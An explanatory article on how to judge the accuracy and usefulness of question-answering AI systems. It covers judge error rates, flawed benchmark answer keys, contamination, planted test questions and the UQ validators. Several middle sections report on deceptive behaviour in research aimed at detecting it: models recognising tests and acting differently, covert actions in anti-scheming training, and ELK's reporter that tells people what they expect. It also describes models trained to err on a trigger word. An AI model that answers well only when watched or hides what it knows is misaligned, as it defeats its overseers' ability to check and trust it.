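# How to evaluate the accuracy and usefulness of answers from oracle-style AI systems

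## What an oracle is and what it means to score its answers

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It does not send emails, move money or run machines, so it affects the world only through people who read its answers. AI safety researchers took up the idea because limiting a system to questions and answers seemed like a cautious way to use one far more capable than its makers. This limit offers little protection unless people can tell good answers from bad ones. Telling them apart, especially when no human yet knows the right answer, is a measurement problem that applies to today's chat assistants as much as to the hypothetical systems that first prompted it.

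### Oracles, genies and today's assistants

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition limits what the system does but doesn't specify how capable it is. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) calls an oracle "a question-answering system". He mostly reserves the word for systems that surpass humans in general intelligence and can answer questions in any domain, but he also counts a pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle for arithmetic and a search engine as a very partial one for general knowledge. Answers from systems well below superintelligence are already difficult to score, so the wider sense of the word is more useful.

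Bostrom contrasts the oracle with a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate to pursue long-range objectives in the world. These designs differ less than they seem to, since someone can ask an oracle for the easiest way to do something and then follow the steps, with much the same result as if a genie had done it. For Bostrom, the real difference is in how people can control each design, and an oracle is the easiest to confine. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, later proposed two restricted versions, a "counterfactual" oracle that is rewarded only for answers nobody reads and a "low-bandwidth" oracle that picks its answer from a short list.

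A chat or research assistant is close to an oracle when people use it only for answers, as they often do. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT users' messages into "asking" (seeking information or clarification), "doing" (wanting an output or a finished task) and "expressing" (sharing views or feelings without a request). Asking made up 49% of messages in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which covers usage up to mid-2025; United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives 40% for doing and 11% for expressing. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, though asking was still the largest category outside work. These shares are only a rough guide to how often people use ChatGPT as an oracle, because a request for an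 analysis, for example, counts as doing even though the analysis may serve as an answer.

The assistants are designed to be more like Bostrom's genie than his oracle, and they are oracles only while someone uses them that way. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and these instructions can require much more than an answer. Many assistants also search the web, run code or edit files before they reply.

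Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that even a system that only answers questions needs some kind of goal. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, he says that the system has to find its answer among all possible responses, and that so few of these are good that something has to steer the search towards them. That something may not count as a goal, and the guide lists the feasibility of oracles without goals as a matter for further research. But some standard has to separate good answers from everything else the system could have produced, and a score is an attempt to write that standard down.

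### Why truth alone does not rank answers

Bostrom notes that an oracle that accepts only yes/no questions could give its best guess as a single bit, perhaps with a few extra bits for its degree of confidence. An oracle that accepts open-ended questions would need a metric to "rank possible truthful answers in terms of their informativeness or appropriateness", but he does not say what the metric would be. He adds in an endnote that, without such a metric, somebody who asks about the outcome of the next election could receive a comprehensive list of the projected positions and momenta of nearby particles.

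Every entry in that list could be true. If the list covered enough particles, the result of the election might even follow from it, but no voter could work it out. The reply "one of the candidates will win, unless there is a tie" is at the other extreme, since it is also true and anyone can read it. Indefinitely many other true replies fall between these two, including ones that give the winner's name, the margin or a district-by-district forecast. A score that checks only for truth gives all of them the same mark. It also favours the emptiest replies, because a vague statement is less likely to be false than a precise one, so a developer who trained a system on such a score would be rewarding vagueness.

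Yes/no questions avoid the difficulty of ranking answers because they permit only two, and exactly one is right if the question is well formed. But a series of yes/no questions can bring the difficulty back. Bostrom points out that a patient asker could extract the entire source code of another AI by asking whether each symbol in turn is a zero. Each one-bit reply is either right or wrong, but judging the quality of the assembled program is again an open-ended problem.

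Even when an answer is a single bit, a scorer still has to find out which bit is right. Determining whether an answer is true and ranking the true answers are therefore separate problems, and a method that solves one may not help with the other.

### How people can check an answer

How hard it is to check an answer depends on the question. If the question is what year the Great Fire of London broke out, any encyclopedia gives the answer, 1666. Someone who asks a system a question like this already knows the answer or can look it up, so they learn something only about the system.

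Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Bostrom gives the example of mathematical proofs. Finding one may take more insight than any human has, while a simple mechanical procedure can check that it is valid, so even an oracle that nobody trusts could be useful here.

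Some forecasts are easy to verify, but only after the event. For example, anyone can check a prediction of which party will win the most seats at the next general election once officials have counted the votes. This is little help to someone who has to act before the vote.

To check whether a new drug lowers the death rate from heart failure, somebody has to run a trial, perhaps with thousands of patients over several years. When each check takes this much work, Bostrom suggests checking a random sample of the oracle's answers and using the results to estimate how accurate the rest are. If a tenth of a large batch of answers were wrong, a random sample of thirty would contain no errors only about 4% of the time (0.9^30), so thirty correct answers are fair evidence that the error rate is below a tenth. Bostrom warns that this method can't be relied on for answers that people are unable to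 verify at all, because a deceptive oracle might answer correctly only where it expects that a check is possible.

Finally, people may not agree on what would settle a question. Two people can accept the same facts about turnout and political knowledge and still give opposite answers on whether sixteen-year-olds should have the vote, because they disagree about what voting is for. Any score for an answer to this question measures, at least in part, how well the answer matches the views of whoever wrote the marking scheme.

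An open question is one whose correct answer nobody knows when the oracle receives it. Unlike the Great Fire question, the election and drug questions are open. The factoring problem is also open if nobody has found the factors yet, but it stops being open within seconds of a right answer. The election question becomes an encyclopedia question once the votes are counted. The voting-age question fits the definition badly because it is unclear whether it has a correct answer.

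### Correct, complete, informative, useful

Suppose a building's heating system keeps losing pressure because a valve in the cellar leaks and a pipe on the third floor is cracked. The owner asks an oracle for the cause.

An answer is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the question asked for. "The cellar valve leaks" is correct but incomplete, because it omits the pipe. An answer is informative to the extent that it narrows the possibilities the asker had left open. "Water is escaping somewhere" is correct, but an owner who has watched the gauge fall for a month probably knew that already. An answer is useful to the extent that the asker does better with it than without it. The full diagnosis is useful to an owner who can call a plumber, but not to a tenant who moves out tomorrow and has no say in repairs, even though it is still correct, complete and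 informative.

A false answer can also be useful. If an oracle attributes a leak to the wrong pipe joint in the right cellar, its answer is false, but the plumber still goes to the room where the drip is easy to see. Usefulness therefore depends on the answer, the asker and the decision being made, so measuring it requires looking at how the asker fares.

Existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, mostly measure the first two properties, but they separate the two differently. *Orbit AI* (2026) tests assistants on questions about a company's documents. A response earns full marks if it contains all the target values, matches at least half of the required concepts and contradicts nothing. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which tests AI "co-scientists" on research questions, is stricter. A language model breaks both the response and the reference answer into single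 facts and rates their overlap from 1 to 5. The top rating requires every fact in the reference answer and no contradiction. A response with all the right figures and half of the concepts could therefore get full marks from *Orbit AI* but not from *HeurekaBench*. *HeurekaBench* also does not penalize additional findings unless they conflict with the reference. This makes sense for research, where an agent may find something real that the reference lacks, but it also lets an answer hide the one important finding among fifty true but trivial ones and keep its rating.

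*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) argues that two labels, correct and incorrect, are too coarse for free-form answers, which can leave things out, add too much, lack support, contradict the reference or accept a false premise in the question. It replaces them with eight classes. The added detail is useful, but all eight classes describe how an answer relates to the question and to a reference answer, and none involves the asker.

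### Judges and their errors

These scoring rules need a ground truth, an answer that people accept as correct for reasons independent of the system under test. They also need a judge, meaning the person, model or procedure that scores the answer. *Orbit AI* uses a fixed set of keywords and text patterns as its judge, and *HeurekaBench* uses the language model GPT-4o. Any judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and the two errors have very different consequences.

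Take a judge who sorts 100 answers to hard questions, of which 20 are in fact correct:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of submitted answers that are correct, is 20%. Recall, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, is 80% (16 out of 20). Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 50% (16 out of 32). The judge reaches the right verdict on 80 of the 100 answers, but a person who relies on its acceptances will be wrong half the time.

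The base rate is responsible. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (here 16 out of 80, or 20%). Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the same judge grades answers to harder questions, and only 5 in 100 are correct, precision drops to about 17%, even though the judge's recall and *f* haven't changed. Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to about 21%. Cutting *f* from 20% to 2%, with recall still at 80%, would lift it to about 68%. When correct answers are rare, precision depends mostly on how well the judge rejects wrong ones.

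That arithmetic supports the term "validators", which *UQ* (2025), a project that puts unsolved questions to language models, uses for its automated judges. *UQ* uses the term because the judges work without ground truth and mainly try to rule out false answers, which is a more modest aim than proving an answer correct.

For open questions, nobody can fill in the upper two rows of the table. The scorer sees only the bottom row, 32 acceptances and 68 rejections. If the scorer knew *r* and *f*, they could calculate the base rate from the share of acceptances *a*, since *b* = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20, and then calculate precision. But the only direct way to measure *r* and *f* is to run the judge on questions whose answers are already known, and the judge may err at different rates on questions that nobody has solved.

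## From questions with known answers to questions without them

The most common argument for trusting an oracle is that it was right whenever people could check, so it is probably right when they can't. This argument is far older than AI. In the *Histories* (translated by A. D. Godley, 1920), Herodotus tells of a king who relied on it and lost his empire.

### How Croesus tested the oracles

In the sixth century BC, Croesus, the king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, was considering an attack on Persia. He wanted an oracle's advice but did not know which oracles to believe, so he sent messengers to test seven of them. On the hundredth day after leaving Sardis, his capital, each messenger had to ask what Croesus was doing at that moment and write down the reply. That day, Croesus cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid. The priestess at Delphi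 described a tortoise boiling with lamb's flesh, with bronze below and above. Croesus also accepted the answer from the oracle of Amphiaraus, though Herodotus could find no record of what it was.

Croesus's question was well designed. He knew the right answer because he had done the cooking, and he thought of what to cook only after the messengers had left, so they couldn't give it away. The answer was also too odd to guess easily, which matters when seven oracles take the same test. If each had a one-in-twenty chance of guessing right, there would be a 30% chance that at least one passed by luck (1 − 0.95^7).

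Croesus then asked Delphi and Amphiaraus the questions he really wanted answered, whether to march against Persia and whether to look for allies. Both replied that he would destroy a great empire if he sent an army, and advised him to befriend the mightiest of the Greeks. He took this to mean Persia's empire, attacked, and destroyed his own instead. When he complained, the priestess answered that he should have asked whose empire the god meant. *Inquiries to Delphi and to Amphiaraus §§53-56.1*, a commentary on the passage, defends his reading, arguing that although the prophecy looks ambiguous by itself, it clearly pointed to Persia when read alongside the advice about allies.

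Before the war, Croesus had consulted Delphi once more to ask whether his reign would last. Herodotus explains that he wanted to make full use of the oracle, "having received true answers from it", but Croesus had verified only one of its answers by then.

A good record on test questions is evidence that a system will answer open questions well only if the reference answers are right, the system has not seen them beforehand, the open questions resemble the test questions, and the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Croesus knew his reference answer and could be fairly sure that nobody had leaked it. But a question about what is in a pot is very unlike a question about how a war will end, and an oracle asked by a foreign envoy what his king is doing right now can guess that it is being tested.

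### Errors in the reference answers

Croesus could easily know the right answer to his own test question. Evaluators of strong AI systems need questions that those systems sometimes get wrong, and the people who write such questions often get the answers wrong themselves.

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the benchmark, reported on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the organisation corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 in its update of 12 June 2026. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

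Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from across the academic subjects, had similar trouble. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, but people have only ever made five atoms of it, and chemists expect it to be a solid. The exam's makers later checked a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag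 a question.

The way the makers chose the questions is probably part of the cause. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that a question went on to human review only if leading models failed it. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. This kind of filter raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong reference answer and that the models can solve 80% of the others. When a model correctly answers a question whose reference answer is wrong, the filter counts this as a failure, so nearly all the faulty questions survive. Out of 1,000 submissions, that leaves about 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%. Human reviewers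 could have removed the faulty questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam using outside experts, repeated attempts by several AI models and a final in-house review. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions fixed formatting or worked solutions, which do not affect scores, so the number of revisions overstates the number of wrong answers. On the items where they changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20% to 50%, reversing the order of the two models.

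Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 37% of the reference answers were plainly wrong, whereas in engineering and the humanities, reviewers mostly could not decide whether the answers were right. An evaluator who wants test questions that resemble open ones will therefore tend to pick those whose reference answers are least certain.

Using AI to help correct a benchmark makes its reference answers a little less independent of the systems it is supposed to score. Zhai and colleagues left final decisions to experts but used models' answers as evidence about which items were faulty, and Epoch AI also used AI assistance in its review of FrontierMath. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but if several models share a misconception, the corrected answer key may now contain it.

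When an oracle is more accurate than its examiners, errors in the answer key look like the oracle's errors. If a fifth of the key is wrong, a perfect oracle will score about 80%, and an oracle that scores 100% has most likely had access to the key. Errors in the key can also distort evaluations of the validators that judge answers, since *UQ* tests its validators on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Answers the system has already seen

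Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in an AI system's training data. Anyone can download the 2,500 public questions of Humanity's Last Exam, so the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI list models released after the exam separately from earlier ones. OpenAI's o1, an earlier model, scored 8.0%, and GPT-5, a later one, scored 25.3%. Much of that gain surely reflects real ability, but scores on the public questions alone cannot show how much. The exam's makers therefore keep a second set of questions private, and Scale Labs says it uses them periodically to measure how far models have overfitted to the public ones. Epoch AI also keeps nearly all of FrontierMath private, although OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it.

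Contamination can raise a system's score on test questions, whose answers it may have memorised, but not its accuracy on questions that nobody has answered. Suppose a system has seen 40% of the questions in a test and gets all of those right, along with 70% of the rest. It scores 82%, but someone who asks it a new question of the same sort should expect a 70% chance of a correct answer.

Epoch AI avoids the problem in one of its evaluations by using unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. Every solution found so far is more recent than the latest published knowledge cutoff of the models it has evaluated. Croesus created the fact he asked about after his messengers had left, and a modern evaluator can do much the same by asking about an unpublished laboratory result, or about an event from last week if the system cannot search the web.

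### Planting known answers among open questions

Suppose a research group has 3,000 open questions for an oracle, and it mixes in 300 whose answers it has established but never published. The oracle gets all 300 right. If its true error rate on such questions were 1%, it would do this only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The group can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, if the oracle answers *n* planted questions with no errors, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is more than about 30.

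| Planted questions, all answered correctly | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Croesus's case is in the top row. The limit also rises quickly with mistakes. One error in 300 puts it at about 1.6%, and six errors put it at about 4%. If 2% of the planted answers were wrong, even a perfect oracle would disagree with the key six times on average. The group should recheck every disagreement, but this won't reveal cases where the oracle and the key make the same mistake.

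These limits apply only to questions of the same kind as the planted ones. If one open question in ten is of some other kind, results on the planted questions give no information about that tenth, and in the worst case the oracle gets all of it wrong. The limit on wrong answers for the whole batch then rises from 1% to about 11% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%). There is reason to expect a difference, because a question gets into a known-answer test only after somebody has answered it and convinced others that the answer is right, which nobody has yet done for an open question. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI write that a high score on their exam would not by itself suggest that a system can do research on its own.

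Bostrom's random check is better if the group can afford it. Experts try to settle 300 of the open questions, drawn at random after the oracle has answered. This tests the oracle on the kind of question the group cares about, though some questions will stay unsettled however much the group spends. Waiting for others to solve the open questions costs less but gives a skewed sample. Epoch AI reports that 17 of its Erdős problems have been solved, and these are presumably among the easier ones, so a model's record on them may overstate how well it would do on the rest.

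### Systems that recognise a test

Planted questions also have to look like real ones, because an oracle might answer correctly only when it expects a check. Bostrom raised this worry as a thought experiment, but researchers have since measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on chats, which is mildly good news for people who test oracles,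 since oracles answer questions rather than carry out tasks. However, these models are from 2025, and newer ones are probably no worse at recognizing tests.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the system does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. The experiment counted covert actions, not factual mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence about an oracle's accuracy.

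Even partial recognition would undermine the planted questions. Suppose an oracle can tell that half of the open questions could not have been planted and answers those carelessly, but never mistakes a planted question for an open one. It would answer all 300 planted questions correctly, yet up to half of its answers to the open questions could be wrong.

*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes what the UK's AI Security Institute learned from writing hundreds of test questions. Question writers often drifted towards "exam-like" questions, far from what a real user would ask. This makes the test less representative and easier to recognise as a test. The simplest remedy is probably to plant questions that someone once asked in earnest and that have since been answered.

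### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

So far, each difficulty has had some remedy, at least in principle. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, gives a counterexample that holds even when the answer key is flawless and the system doesn't try to behave differently under test.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences. It includes a predictor that takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions, then predicts what the cameras will show next. To predict well, it has to represent what is happening in the room, including things the cameras miss. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place, the footage will look fine. But the predictor may still contain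 the information that the diamond is gone, because it has modelled the theft.

To get at this information, the owners train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People write down the right answers for many scenarios in which they can tell what happened, and reward the reporter when its answers match.

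Two very different reporters would answer perfectly on the questions people can check. One, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the direct translator, finds whatever in the predictor's state stands for the diamond and reports on that. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person would believe after seeing the footage. The two agree on those questions because the person's belief is correct. The owners wanted a reporter for cases like the screen, but there the two disagree, and the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

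More testing does not help. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that the two reporters are equally likely. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by

P(correct | direct translator) / P(correct | human simulator),

and on checkable questions both probabilities are 1. After ten thousand correct answers the odds are still even.

Mistakes in the answer key make matters worse, because they can lead training to favour the wrong model. Suppose people label 1,000 scenarios and the footage fools them in 20. The direct translator, which reports the truth, scores 980. The human simulator, which predicts what the labellers would say, makes the same 20 mistakes and scores 1,000. This applies only to mistakes that a good model of the labellers could predict, such as common misconceptions and convincing illusions, rather than a slip of the pen in one chemistry answer.

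Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to make training more likely to produce the direct translator, and they find a possible counterexample to each. One idea is to penalise reporters that use a lot of computation, since simulating a person's reasoning takes a lot of it. But translation might need even more if the predictor represents the world very differently from humans. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outside proposals. It received 197 and paid $274,000 in prizes for promising ideas, but did not declare the problem solved.

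The key question is how likely a human simulator is in practice. The report's goal is a method that works in the worst case, and it doesn't claim that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Many researchers who accept its reasoning doubt that the worst case is typical.

### Experiments on easy and hard questions

The most direct reason for optimism comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones. If training on answers that people can check taught models to imitate those people's limits, they should do worse on harder questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level subjects. Models trained only on easy questions often did about as well on the hard ones as models trained on hard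 questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to grade answers at the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark and found that it could usefully pick out good answers at the harder levels.

Later work is less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had done on them, instead of by human ideas of difficulty such as school grade. On this measure, transfer between difficulty levels was often limited, and neither easy nor hard training data brought consistent gains across the whole range. Earlier work may have succeeded partly because a college question is not always much harder than a school question for a model trained on textbooks at both levels.

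These experiments also share a limitation that better datasets won't remove, which is that the researchers could score the hard questions only because somebody knew the answers. The labels in all of the experiments were mostly right, so a model had little to gain from simulating a mistaken labeller.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then tried to recover the right answer from the models' internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the network. Measured by how well it separated true statements from false ones, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% when the questions were harder than those it had trained on. So a model can give a wrong answer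 while a right one remains readable inside it. However, these models still gave right answers when "Bob" was absent, so their knowledge was probably easier to find than it would be in a system that had only ever learned to say what its judges believe.

A more recent approach builds something very like the reporter. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take in another model's internal activity and answer plain-language questions about it. These activation oracles could recover facts that the researchers had trained into a model and that appeared nowhere in the text it was given, even though the oracles had never trained on a model altered in this way. But the researchers could score the answers because they knew which facts they had put in. Anyone who uses such a tool to find out what information a model holds about an open question has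 to assume, as Croesus did, that it will be as accurate there as it was on questions with known answers.

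## Checking an answer to a question nobody has solved

Someone who can't rely on an oracle's track record can still check each answer. This helps only if checking an answer is easier than finding it, because someone who has to solve the problem again gains little from the oracle. Factorisations and formal proofs are far easier to check than to find. Many claims about history or causes are not much easier to check, and some may be harder.

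### Why some answers are easy to check

The factors of 8,633 and a formal proof are both easy to check because the answer itself contains everything a checker needs. It doesn't matter whether the answer came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a deceptive system.

A small change to the question removes the advantage. If the oracle answers that 8,641 is prime, it is claiming that no number other than 1 and 8,641 divides it, and the simplest check by hand is to divide it by each of the 24 primes up to 89. One example can prove that something exists, but a claim that nothing of a certain kind exists covers every candidate. Mathematicians have found shorter ways to certify primes, but historians rarely have a comparable way to check that something didn't exist.

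Many historical questions contain a claim of this harder kind. One of the unsolved questions that *UQ* puts to language models is about the first overland road from Sweden to Finland. A document from 1622 that mentions the road would prove that it existed by then, but not that it was the first, because an older document may sit unread in an archive. Causal claims are harder still. To check whether the road made a town grow, the checker has to estimate how the town would have grown without it, which no archive records. The checker does much the same research as whoever produced the answer, and can make the same mistakes.

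An answer to an unsolved question is usually easier to prove wrong than to prove right, since one invented source or impossible date may disprove it. A judge can therefore be good at rejecting such answers but poor at confirming them.

### How *UQ* chose its questions

*UQ* started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. It kept only questions that were at least two years old, had enough views and votes, and had no answers at all. Because "why" questions can be open-ended or subjective, it also dropped every question with that word in its title, so many causal questions never reached the validators.

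These rules left 33,916 questions. GPT-4o attempted each one, and a second model, o4-mini, judged whether the question was clear, objective and solvable in principle, how likely the attempt was to be right, and how likely an expert was to solve it. Filtering on these judgments left 7,685 questions, from which people selected the final 500. For the busiest sites, they relied mostly on users' votes. Two mathematics sites and one for theoretical computer science supplied 349 of the 500. Another 35 came from a science fiction site, where someone might ask for the title of a story they half remember.

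None of these steps proves that a question is unsolved. A question may go two years without an answer because it is hard, or only because nobody who knew the answer saw it. The researchers solved one of the 500 questions while examining the data, and a Stack Exchange user solved another.

### How the validators work

The main validator uses OpenAI's o3 as its judge and works in three stages. First, o3 reads the answer, infers the question it answers, and compares that with the real question to catch off-topic answers. It then looks for factual, logical and arithmetical errors. Finally, it judges whether the answer is accurate and complete. The model makes three passes at each stage, and the validator rejects the answer if any pass gives an unfavourable verdict. A stricter version runs the same stages with both o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accepts an answer only if both models do.

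In one case, a candidate proof in measure theory assumed that functions that are zero outside a limited region can approximate any bounded continuous function as closely as one likes. The judge rejected the proof at the second stage with a counterexample, the function that equals 1 everywhere. Checking this way is easier than finding an answer, because one counterexample invalidates the proof and the judge does not need a correct proof of its own.

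The researchers tested the validators' accuracy on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where they could compare each verdict with the official answer. o3 answered about 20% of these questions correctly but correctly judged about 65% of other models' answers. As models improved, their verdicts improved faster than their answers. *UQ* presents this widening gap as support for the idea that checking is easier than answering.

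However, the two percentages measure different things. A judge can only accept or reject each answer, so if a fifth or fewer of the answers were right, it could have scored 80% or more by rejecting everything. Comparing how often a judge accepts right answers with how often it accepts wrong ones is more informative. The reported precision and recall for simple prompts imply that o3 accepted 78% of right answers and about 45% of wrong ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 91% of right answers and 89% of wrong ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

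### What an acceptance is worth

The two-model version had the highest precision, at 40%, with a recall of 24.6%. It judged 500 answers, of which 65 were right, and these figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Validator accepts | Validator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 411 | 435 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

The validator reached the right verdict on 427 of the 500 answers (85.4%). A judge that rejected every answer without reading it would have scored 87%. Accuracy is a poor way to compare judges when right answers are rare, because it strongly favors judges that reject most answers.

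The validator is still more useful than the judge that rejects everything. It accepted 24.6% of the right answers and 5.5% of the wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 4.5. For these questions, that raises the chance from 13% to 40%. If only 2% of the submitted answers were right, the formula for precision would give

(0.246 × 0.02) / (0.246 × 0.02 + 0.055 × 0.98) ≈ 8%.

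The same calculation for other base rates, and for the version that uses o3 alone, gives:

| Share of submitted answers that are right | Precision, two models | Precision, o3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 40% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 14% |
| 2% | 8% | 6% |
| 1% | 4% | 3% |

If 2% of the answers were right, a team that submitted 1,000 answers to the two-model version would get back about 59, of which 5 would be right. The validator would have discarded the other 15 right answers.

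Stricter checking does not reliably help. When o3 made five passes at each stage instead of three, its precision fell from 31% to 26% and its recall from 34% to 25%, because the extra passes removed a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

The 40% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 40 acceptances, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 55%. Faulty reference answers add to the uncertainty. The validator seemed to accept a wrong answer in 24 cases, but if the submitted answer was right and the official answer wrong in just four of them, the true precision was 50%.

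All these models date from 2025, and their successors are much stronger. Better judges would raise recall and accept fewer wrong answers, and better answerers would raise the base rate. But people ask harder questions as systems improve, which lowers the base rate again.

### Why weak judges cannot rank models

A developer may not need to know how many answers are right if the validator can tell which of two models is better. In *UQ*'s experiments, weak validators often could not. *UQ* ranked several models with six validators of varying strength, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one of them. Only the strongest validator, the three-stage o3 pipeline, reproduced the true order.

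A judge can rank a worse model above a better one if it accepts a larger share of the worse model's wrong answers. Suppose model A gets 20% of its answers right and model B gets 15%, and a judge accepts 80% of the right answers from each. If it also accepts 50% of A's wrong answers and 60% of B's, it approves 56% of A's answers overall and 63% of B's.

The researchers found such biases. Gemini overrated its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. The three-stage pipeline removed most of this favouritism. A developer also can't just choose the model that answers best as the judge, because Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more of the exam questions correctly than o3 but, with a simple prompt, judged answers less accurately.

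### What people found among the accepted answers

The researchers then ran seven reasoning models and GPT-4o on all 500 unsolved questions and scored their answers with the o3 validator. At least one answer passed for 144 questions. People with relevant expertise, including some of the original askers, examined answers to 91 of those questions and found a correct answer to 10.

That is 11%, far below the 31% precision the same validator had on exam questions. Wrong answers are overrepresented in the checked sample because they are quicker to settle. Across all 144 questions, the share with a correct accepted answer could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 53 had one, to 44%, if all of them did. It is probably much closer to 7%.

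The results can also be used to test whether a validator's error rates carry over from questions with known answers to open ones. On the exam, the o3 pipeline accepted 34.4% of right answers and 11.3% of wrong ones. If those rates held for the unsolved questions, a developer could calculate the share of a model's answers that were right from the share that were accepted. OpenAI's o3-pro had 15% of its answers accepted, which would mean that 16% of all its answers and more than a third of the accepted ones were right. Reviewers confirmed only 4 of the 46 they examined. For o3, with 8.8% accepted, the same calculation gives (0.088 − 0.113) / (0.344 − 0.113), or about −11%, which is impossible. At least one of the error rates must have changed between the two sets of questions.

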